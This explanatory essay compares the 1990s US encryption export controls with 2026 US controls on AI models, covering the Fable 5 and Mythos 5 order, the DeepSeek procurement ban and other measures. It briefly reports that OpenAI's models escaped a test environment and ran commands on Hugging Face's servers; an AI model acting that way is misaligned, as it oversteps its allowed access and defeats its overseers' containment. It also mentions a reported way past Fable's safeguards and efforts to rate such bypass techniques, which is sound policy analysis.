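China's draft export controls are meant to keep certain software in the country by acting before anyone abroad has a copy. The US government tried to do the same with encryption for decades and largely gave up in January 2000.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each added bit doubles the number. An eavesdropper who can't find a flaw in the method has to try one key after another, and on average will find the right one halfway through.

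### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were armed forces and governments, so the United States put it on its munitions list. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted as few foreigners as possible to have good encryption.

The munitions rules were strict. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that an exporter needed a licence for each product and customer, and that getting one could take months. Officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere. The Commerce Department's rules for "dual-use" goods, such as civilian aircraft, were milder and took foreign suppliers into account.

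In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, who later co-wrote that history, and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The NSA tried to restrain such research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering institute that a talk by Hellman's group might violate export law, but the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped a committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the agency. The government could still control cryptographic products, because companies needed licences to sell them abroad.

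In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to quickly approve exports of products with keys of up to 40 bits. Companies could sell stronger products in the United States. Netscape, for example, had a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

### The breaking of a 40-bit key

In July 1995 Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted session from the export version of Netscape's browser and challenged readers to decipher it. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the 40-bit key in eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, after trying a little more than half the possible keys. Another group had found it two hours earlier. Doligez's announcement, which included the full key, is preserved on the security mailing list Bugtraq.

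Doligez's machines tried about 800,000 keys a second between them. At that speed, longer keys would have taken far longer to find:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at Doligez's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 8 days |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 1,400 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 370,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 7 × 10²⁴ years |

Netscape estimated that breaking one encrypted session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time. In January 1996 a student did it for $584, according to a press release on the Cypherpunks mailing list. Two years later, enthusiasts built a machine for about $250,000 that could break a 56-bit key within days. No foreseeable improvement of this kind would make it practical to break a 128-bit key.

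Diffie and Landau estimate that one personal computer could have broken a 40-bit key in about a month in 1992. That estimate looks too low, since Doligez needed the equivalent of more than two years on a single workstation. Even so, 40-bit keys were clearly too weak for anything that had to stay secret for long.

### PGP and the printed book

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to American sites, but it soon reached users abroad, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations. The investigation lasted three years, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from the think tank New America.

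Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a buyer abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The government didn't challenge the book, apparently because the First Amendment protects printed matter. It then dropped the case against Zimmermann without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book was the reason.

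The rules treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about exporting a cryptography textbook and a disk containing code printed in the book. The department let him export the book but classified the disk as a munition. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to introduce strong encryption that it could decrypt. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and would give both halves to investigators with legal authority. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough Clipper phones to make them the standard.

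Only two of the 320 public comments the government received were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption, and few customers bought the chip.

President Bill Clinton's administration turned to the export rules for leverage, letting companies export stronger encryption if they arranged for an approved third party to hold copies of the keys. The plan depended on other countries adopting similar systems, since foreign customers could otherwise buy products that didn't require handing over keys. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea, and the European Commission rejected it as bad for privacy and probably ineffective.

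### What the courts held

The US export rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to make fun of these rules. It could turn a one-way hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued.

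In May 1999, two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. They held that source code is expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, they had no deadline once an application reached the president, and no court could review their decision. A system with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review might therefore have survived. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that computers run directly and most companies sell.

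The court withdrew the ruling in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein considered the new rules too burdensome as well, and the litigation continued into 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rules would directly reduce it. The judges didn't decide whether the export controls met this test and left the lower court to consider the relaxed rules. As a result,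 neither case produced a lasting appeals-court decision that the controls were unconstitutional.

### From munitions to retail products

The Clinton administration relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 it took most commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department's control. At first this changed less than it seemed to, because many of the officials moved too. Commerce normally made exceptions for software that was already public or available from foreign suppliers, but as the Ninth Circuit noted, it didn't apply them to encryption.

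For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The administration dropped this condition in September 1998. By then, customers wanted 128-bit keys, which took little more computing power.

The administration also sought help from other countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, had replaced a Cold War body that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1998 its members agreed not to control mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. But each member made its own licensing decisions, and some had never restricted encryption. Support for controls weakened further after reports that a US-led surveillance network called Echelon was intercepting commercial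 communications in Europe. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now all wanted protection from American eavesdropping.

On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would remove nearly all export limits on retail encryption products. The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. Companies could export these products with keys of any length after a single review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. Someone who published open-source encryption code only had to notify the Commerce Department. The government kept controls on sales to foreign governments and sanctioned countries, and on equipment for protecting national communications networks, which are the NSA's main targets. Diffie and Landau call the new rules "a clever compromise".

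The European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners that June, and the United States matched it in July.

### Why the government gave up

Copies of PGP had spread abroad by the early 1990s, but the controls lasted until 2000 because they worked on large companies. Microsoft, for example, couldn't break export law unnoticed. Open-source software, written by volunteers in many countries, was harder to control. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

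Foreign companies could supply strong encryption too. Kehl and colleagues cite a George Washington University study from June 1999 that found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, the products were about as good as American ones. This was strong evidence that a determined buyer could get good encryption, though most people used the encryption that came with their American software.

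American companies expected heavy losses. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that the controls would cost $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The institute was hardly neutral, since it had joined civil liberties groups in a brief in Bernstein's case. But many computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, so they had good reason to worry.

Electronic commerce increased demand for encryption because shoppers had to send their card numbers over the internet. But the controls hadn't prevented this commerce from growing, and Bernstein points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that it was already booming by 1999. The government had also been more lenient with products that protected financial data.

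The timing suggests Congress forced the final retreat. A bill to lift most of the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members. It had passed five committees and was heading for a vote when the White House announced the new policy. By acting first, the administration kept the power to write the rules itself. It also avoided the risk that the Supreme Court would side with Bernstein. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, also needed Silicon Valley's support.

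Congress acted after the largest US software companies had complained for years that they were losing business to foreign competitors. It might have paid little attention to Zimmermann and Bernstein alone.

### Weak security at home and in 2015

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and the versions had to work together, so many companies sold the weaker one everywhere. Diffie and Landau call the policy "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography abroad and at home.

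Some of the weak encryption created to comply with the export controls outlasted them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method. The designers of this process had included deliberately weak methods for export, including one that used 512-bit RSA keys. RSA is a public-key system, and attackers can break it by factoring a large number, which is much easier than trying every key. A 512-bit RSA key is therefore far weaker than a 128-bit symmetric key. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that mainstream software still supported these export methods in 2015.

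Engineers thought this was harmless because modern browsers never requested the weak methods and they believed few servers offered them. In March 2015, researchers revealed the FREAK attack. An attacker between the browser and the website could request a weak key from the site, and a bug made the browser accept it. The attacker could then factor the key and read the traffic, including passwords. More than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

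Logjam followed two months later and used a flaw in the protocol itself. The website signs its part of the exchange, but the signature doesn't cover the choice of method, so an attacker can pass off a weak exchange as a normal one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that 8.4% of the million most popular sites with secure connections were vulnerable. Most of them used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of preparation for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

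The export controls were only part of the cause of these flaws. Programmers had 15 years to remove the weak methods after the government stopped requiring them, and FREAK also needed a separate bug. But neither attack would have existed if the government hadn't demanded weak encryption.

### Failure or useful delay?

Kehl and colleagues, who campaign for strong encryption, treat the whole episode as a mistake. The Economic Strategy Institute concluded that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security". Critics at the time argued that criminals and hostile governments could already get strong encryption, while ordinary people had only the weak encryption in mass-market products.

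Diffie and Landau also opposed the controls, but they say that the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. They explain how the controls could help the NSA even when its most careful targets had PGP. An interception system must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. An encrypted message stands out when few people use encryption, but if many do, even with 40-bit keys, it is harder to pick out the messages worth keeping. The controls therefore had intelligence value because they slowed the adoption of encryption by ordinary users.

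The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who looked for it, but they did much better at keeping it out of the products most people used, at least until the late 1990s. How much the NSA learned as a result is secret, so nobody outside the government can properly weigh it against the lost sales and the weak security.

The government showed little interest in returning to its earlier controls. A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither President George W. Bush's administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea.

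## Does the cryptography comparison hold for AI models?

When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, many people in computer security thought of the 1990s dispute over encryption. ISACA, a professional body for auditing and security specialists, pointed out that the government had once treated strong encryption as a munition too. Corgea, a security company, called the new dispute the "same movie". LMG Security (2026), another security firm, argued that a ban only moves an ability elsewhere, because the model is "already global".

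The comparison fits the copying of finished models well and the building of new ones badly. Hosted models like Anthropic's fall somewhere in between.

### Encryption and AI models side by side

| | Encryption in the 1990s | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Almost free | Almost free, once someone has the weights |
| Foreign suppliers | Over 500 companies in nearly 70 countries | A few leading developers, mostly Chinese |
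| Making a good one | One skilled programmer or a small team | Tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months |
| Running it | Any personal computer | A laptop for small models, two or more servers for the largest |
| Useful life | Often decades | Better models appear within months |
| Main fear | Criminals and foreign governments hide their messages | Attackers misuse a model, or people lose control of it |

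Foreign suppliers weakened US encryption controls because customers who couldn't buy an American product could buy a foreign one that was about as good. Customers now have similar alternatives for much ordinary AI work. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, a Chinese model. But the supply of leading models is far more concentrated than the supply of encryption was. The United States would mainly need China's help to stop most new leading open-weight models, whereas it would have needed the help of dozens of governments to stop new encryption products in 1999.

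Controls also lose business for the country that imposes them, and its companies object. American software makers lobbied Congress against them for years in the 1990s. Lawfare reports that in 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

Neither technology reveals what its user intends. A bank and a drug smuggler can use the same cipher, and a request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. This is why Anthropic's classifiers raise false alarms. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who partly fools them still gets nothing dangerous. Companies that sold encryption software had no such filter because they never saw their customers' messages, and developers of open-weight models are in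 the same position.

### Building, running and replacing a model

Phil Zimmermann released PGP as a lone programmer, and Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a graduate student. People abroad could do the same because researchers had published the methods. Encryption ran on ordinary computers, so officials could not limit it by restricting hardware. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of chips as well as knowledge of the methods, and a government can restrict the chips. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to some remote use of computing power in foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

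One part of an AI system, the harness, does resemble a cipher, because people can write one without a data centre. A harness is the ordinary software that gives a model tools, such as web search, and directs its work. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a company in Prague that reproduced some of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos with a much smaller model and a better harness. Better harnesses can therefore make released models more capable without further training, and chip controls won't prevent this.

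A sound cipher with a long key can protect messages for decades, so someone abroad who had PGP in the 1990s needed little more from the United States. Someone who downloads a leading AI model, however, will want a better one within a year, so governments get a new chance to impose controls with each model. But an old model can still be used to attack people who never update their software.

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. When the export controls ended, shoppers and companies could communicate more safely, and the main losers were people who wanted to read their messages. AI can protect its users too. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that open models may be the only affordable way to detect fraudulent emails and intrusions on billions of devices. But a model can also attack other people's computers, sometimes without anyone asking it to. In July 2026 OpenAI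 disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A cipher can't do that, so wrongly lifting controls on AI could do much more harm than wrongly lifting them on encryption.

### Why US export rules leave out published weights

US export rules generally don't apply to software and technology already freely available to the public. A company may therefore need a licence to send a file to one foreign customer but not to post the same file publicly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, this exclusion reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

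Other American laws have similar gaps. Stout points out that if the government put Moonshot on its export blacklist, American companies would need licences to sell to it, but Americans could still download its models. The president's emergency powers over foreign transactions don't extend to "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

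The exclusion for published material is a regulation, and the government can make exceptions to it, as it did for encryption in the 1990s. If it made another for model weights, a developer could sue, and the courts would have to decide whether weights are a form of speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights usually aren't protected speech. The judges who sided with Bernstein compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to explain ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand by reading. Rozenshtein compares them to object code, which the judges left out of their ruling. He also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which isn't speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain it.

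PGP's source code was printed as a book, which a programmer could read to learn how the program worked. Printing Kimi K3's weights would produce a far longer text, from which nobody would learn much. At half a byte per parameter, each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up one printed character, so the weights would fill 560,000 volumes of 1,000 pages each, with 5,000 characters on a page.

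Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest against regulation, which would express an opinion. The government could still restrict this if it had an important reason unrelated to the message. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Clear criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court would answer the objections that the judges raised in Bernstein's case. The encryption cases are therefore more useful for designing a licensing system for weights than for deciding whether the government may require licenses at all.

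### The January 2025 rule on weights

The United States has put model weights on its export control list only once. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need about three months to do that many.

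The rule exempted open-weight models because officials judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also gives a political reason, the fierce opposition to a Californian bill that would have regulated open models. Under the exemption, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company but could publish them to the whole world without one. The State Department made a similar distinction in 1994, when it let Phil Karn export a book of code but not a disk with the same code.

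This was more reasonable than it sounds, because a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model was unlikely to give it away just to avoid a licence. The government therefore mainly had to worry about private transfers and theft.

The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since few people would smuggle weights worse than those they could download for free. It would have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. If officials had measured power by general test scores, the rule would have stopped covering the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 after about two months, when Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up.

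President Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, complaining that it "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, it went further than the rule had by restricting access to two models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on releasing advanced models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that officials had 60 days to decide how to measure a model's hacking ability and which models were capable enough to cover. Ten days into that period, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

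Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

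Commerce didn't explain its security concern in the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, later gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Forecast International cites a Politico report that officials told Amodei the NSA had confirmed the technique. It also cites a Semafor report, based on one source, that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Fable.

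Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would practically stop. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic found that every model it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the test on Kimi. If Anthropic is right, the order did not reduce the danger that prompted it.

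The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a think tank, criticises the government for using export controls selectively against a company it disliked, without published criteria. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The order is therefore weak evidence of how well a consistent licensing system would work.

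### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows licence requirements for goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. But Commerce restricted foreigners from every country, including close allies.

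Both grounds also apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting a foreign customer use software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

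According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably reply that access to a model gives away the technology because foreign users can distil it. But under the existing rules, showing a foreigner object code inside the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model an export.

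A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models, ending the order after 18 days. The withdrawal left the legal question unresolved.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes from the reversal that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That probably contributed, but the government also got something in return. Anthropic added a classifier and promised officials earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and computing power for their research. Anthropic and the government had no common scale in June for judging techniques that get round safeguards, so Anthropic also began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed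 scale rates a technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it.

### What the order did to users and rivals

The government stopped hundreds of millions of people from using a model by sending one letter to one company. It had no such power over PGP. But the letter also stopped Americans from using the model, much as the encryption controls had weakened security at home.

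Substitutes arrived quickly, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, told customers around the world to use open-weight models so that Washington couldn't cut them off. Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the order did lasting damage to trust in American AI. The announcements show that competitors saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many customers switched in those 18 days.

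GLM-5.2 was a good substitute if a company wanted help with programming, but a worse one if an attacker wanted the abilities of Mythos 5, because it was still some way behind the best closed models at hacking. Keeping the order in force would probably have delayed such attackers for some months.

The government later gave another reason to worry about foreign access. Stout reports that in July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. If he was right, a closed American model helped create an open-weight Chinese one. But Fable was available for only three days in June and then from July 1, and K3 went online on July 16. Moonshot might have used Fable's answers late in training, but it had too little time to build the whole model that way.

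Barring foreign users might not stop distillation. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. People who open accounts under false identities can also lie about their nationality. Encryption exporters didn't have this problem, because nobody could learn to make a strong cipher from messages encrypted with it.

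### Which lessons from the 1990s apply?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the Fable episode proves that the United States can't stay ahead by denying its technology to others. Stout argues that export controls work best on physical goods that governments can identify and isolate, and that model weights are nearly the opposite. Both arguments are strong for released models.

For those models, the precedent is even more discouraging than it looks. The encryption controls helped the NSA by slowing ordinary users, but they never stopped determined people, who are the ones a government has to stop if it fears cyberattacks or biological weapons.

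Others think the comparison does not hold before a model's weights are published. Corgea, despite its remark about the same movie, points out that a hosted model has a "real chokepoint" because a government can control access through a single company, which makes restrictions easier to enforce than they ever were for encryption. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

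Chips are an obvious point of control for AI, and encryption had nothing like them. The licence that Bernstein fought in the 1990s was a form of review before publication, but it applied to every researcher with an idea for a cipher. A similar rule for leading AI models would apply to a few large companies, which have lawyers and already test their models before release. An article in Just Security proposes judging each model by the risks it would add and giving only approved researchers access to the most dangerous ones. It opposes export controls on open models, partly because they do nothing about misuse at home.

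The failure of the encryption controls also doesn't rule out duties for developers of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on such models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

Schneier expects any ban on a model to delay the problem only briefly, because he assumes open models are less than a year behind. He thinks the delay might be useful if the world used it to agree on what to do, but he sees no way for that to happen. However, defenders can use even a short delay without such an agreement, as they did with Mythos Preview.

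## What can governments still enforce against models already released?

In October 2026 the US government announced a ban on DeepSeek's products in its civilian agencies, but left companies and private users free to keep them. Governments can't delete every copy of a released model, but they can give orders to the websites, cloud companies and contractors that help people get and run it, and they can punish people who misuse it.

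| Measure | Who has to obey | US position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | In force against DeepSeek |
| Entity List | Companies that export American goods and technology | DeepSeek approved for listing, but still not listed in June |
| Takedown from hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | No order |
| Duties on cloud companies | Companies that rent out chips or host models | Nothing aimed at released models |
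| Liability | Companies that host or use a model | Considered |
| Prosecution of misuse | Anyone the courts can reach | A priority since June |

### Removing DeepSeek from government systems

A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS dated the order July 24, 2026, and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 20. Agencies have 60 days to request an exception, but the notice doesn't specify whether that period starts from the order's date or its publication. If it started on July 24, it ended four weeks before the order was published.

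Most of the risks that DHS lists come from DeepSeek's app and website. The company's servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to them, and users must provide personal data to open an account. These risks don't apply to an American contractor that runs the weights on its own machines. DHS also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would apply to the contractor. The order nevertheless treats the app and the weights alike.

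An agency can easily find DeepSeek's app on an official phone, but finding DeepSeek's weights inside a supplier's customer-service software is much harder. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls such products a major tracking challenge. The government relies mainly on contractors to report themselves. Every new federal contract since December 2023 has had to include clauses on orders of this kind, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* says contractors must check for new orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they supply, which doesn't have to include an audit. DHS purchasing rules put the ban on violating an order in the same section as the ban on TikTok.

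A contractor could break the order without knowing it, because DeepSeek has published versions of its R1 model that it built on Qwen and Llama, and other developers have adapted those. It is also unclear whether a product counts as "developed using" DeepSeek if its maker only trained it on DeepSeek's answers.

Governments commonly ban AI models from their own devices. Several American states did so within weeks of DeepSeek suddenly becoming popular in January 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers that February (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). These bans protect government data, but they weren't designed to stop anyone from misusing a model.

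### Blacklists and sanctions

The Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, restricts what American companies send to a listed company, as the Reuters report in Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) explains. It does not restrict what they use from that company, so ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, is wrong to say that listing Chinese AI companies would effectively block American access to their technology.

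Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List can make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but it does nothing about the models the company has already published. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025. The company kept publishing models, and in October 2026 Amazon's cloud business made GLM-5.3 available to its customers, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state media outlet.

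A committee of several government departments approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but Commerce didn't publish the decision. More than 100 other Chinese companies were in the same position in June 2026, and Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over ten years. Reuters' sources said officials feared a quarrel with Beijing. So even a measure that was legally ready depended on trade relations.

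The Defense Department keeps a separate list of companies it considers to be helping China's military. It named Alibaba and Baidu in February 2026 and withdrew the list minutes later without explanation, as Bloomberg Government's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026) reports. In June the Department of Defense (2026) published an almost identical notice, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The law behind the list only requires the department to publish it. Another law bars the department from signing contracts with listed companies from June 30, 2026, but downloading Alibaba's Qwen models does not require a contract with the company.

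Full financial sanctions would go further and forbid Americans to do any business with a developer. They could cut off Moonshot's income from American customers of its hosted service, but they would do much less to stop free downloads, partly because of the exemption for "informational materials".

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and liability

Hugging Face is an American company, so a US law could make it delete a model, and officials could check compliance by looking at the site. Altered copies under other names are a bigger problem, but the site could find many of them by comparing weights, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If staff then spent five minutes on each of Qwen's roughly 150,000 derivatives, the review would take 12,500 hours, which is between six and seven years of work for one person but manageable for a large company.

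The order would not reach ModelScope in China, peer-to-peer networks or copies people have already saved. In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

Cloud companies could do more, though how much depends on what they sell. If Amazon runs GLM-5.3 itself and charges customers by the token, it can screen their requests with a classifier, as Anthropic does for its own models. If a customer rents bare servers and loads its own copy, the cloud company sees the number of chips, the hours and the payment, but usually not which model is running. It would have to inspect customers' private work to find out, and many customers would object.

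Governments could at least make cloud companies check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed this in January 2024 for foreign customers of American providers, but it hadn't adopted the rule when President Biden left office. A customer can evade such a check by using a stolen identity, a front company or a provider in another country.

Courts, rather than inspectors, enforce liability. In July 2026 Axios reported that officials had earlier considered an executive order that would require American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and pay if the systems were later compromised. If a cloud company earns $5 million a year from hosting a model and sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion, its expected annual loss is $10 million, so it will drop the model unless it can reduce that chance below 0.5%. Many hosts would probably drop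 the model, since nobody can yet prove that a set of weights has no hidden flaws.

As reported, the proposal covered attacks on the hosted system. If a gang used the same model to attack a hospital, the hospital would apparently have had no claim. Wider liability could cover such victims, but they would have to prove which model the gang used and where it ran. They would have no host to sue if the gang ran the model on its own machines.

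### From the July debate to the August framework

The debate in Washington became more heated after Moonshot put Kimi K3 online. On July 20, Axios described options that included the Entity List, official warnings about Chinese models, and rules that would use supply-chain powers against them. Officials worried about innovation had blocked some of these ideas before, but several had since left. Those who remained reportedly preferred gradual discouragement to a ban. One source called the gradual approach "slower and more durable".

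The government carried out part of that plan. DHS signed the DeepSeek order four days later. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies were warning about how the companies had built their models, and didn't tell anyone to stop using them.

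Opponents had powerful supporters, including Nvidia and the others who signed the letter against broad restrictions. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The accusation may be fair, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, because it sells chips to run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in late July, and its staff took part in the August meetings on testing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

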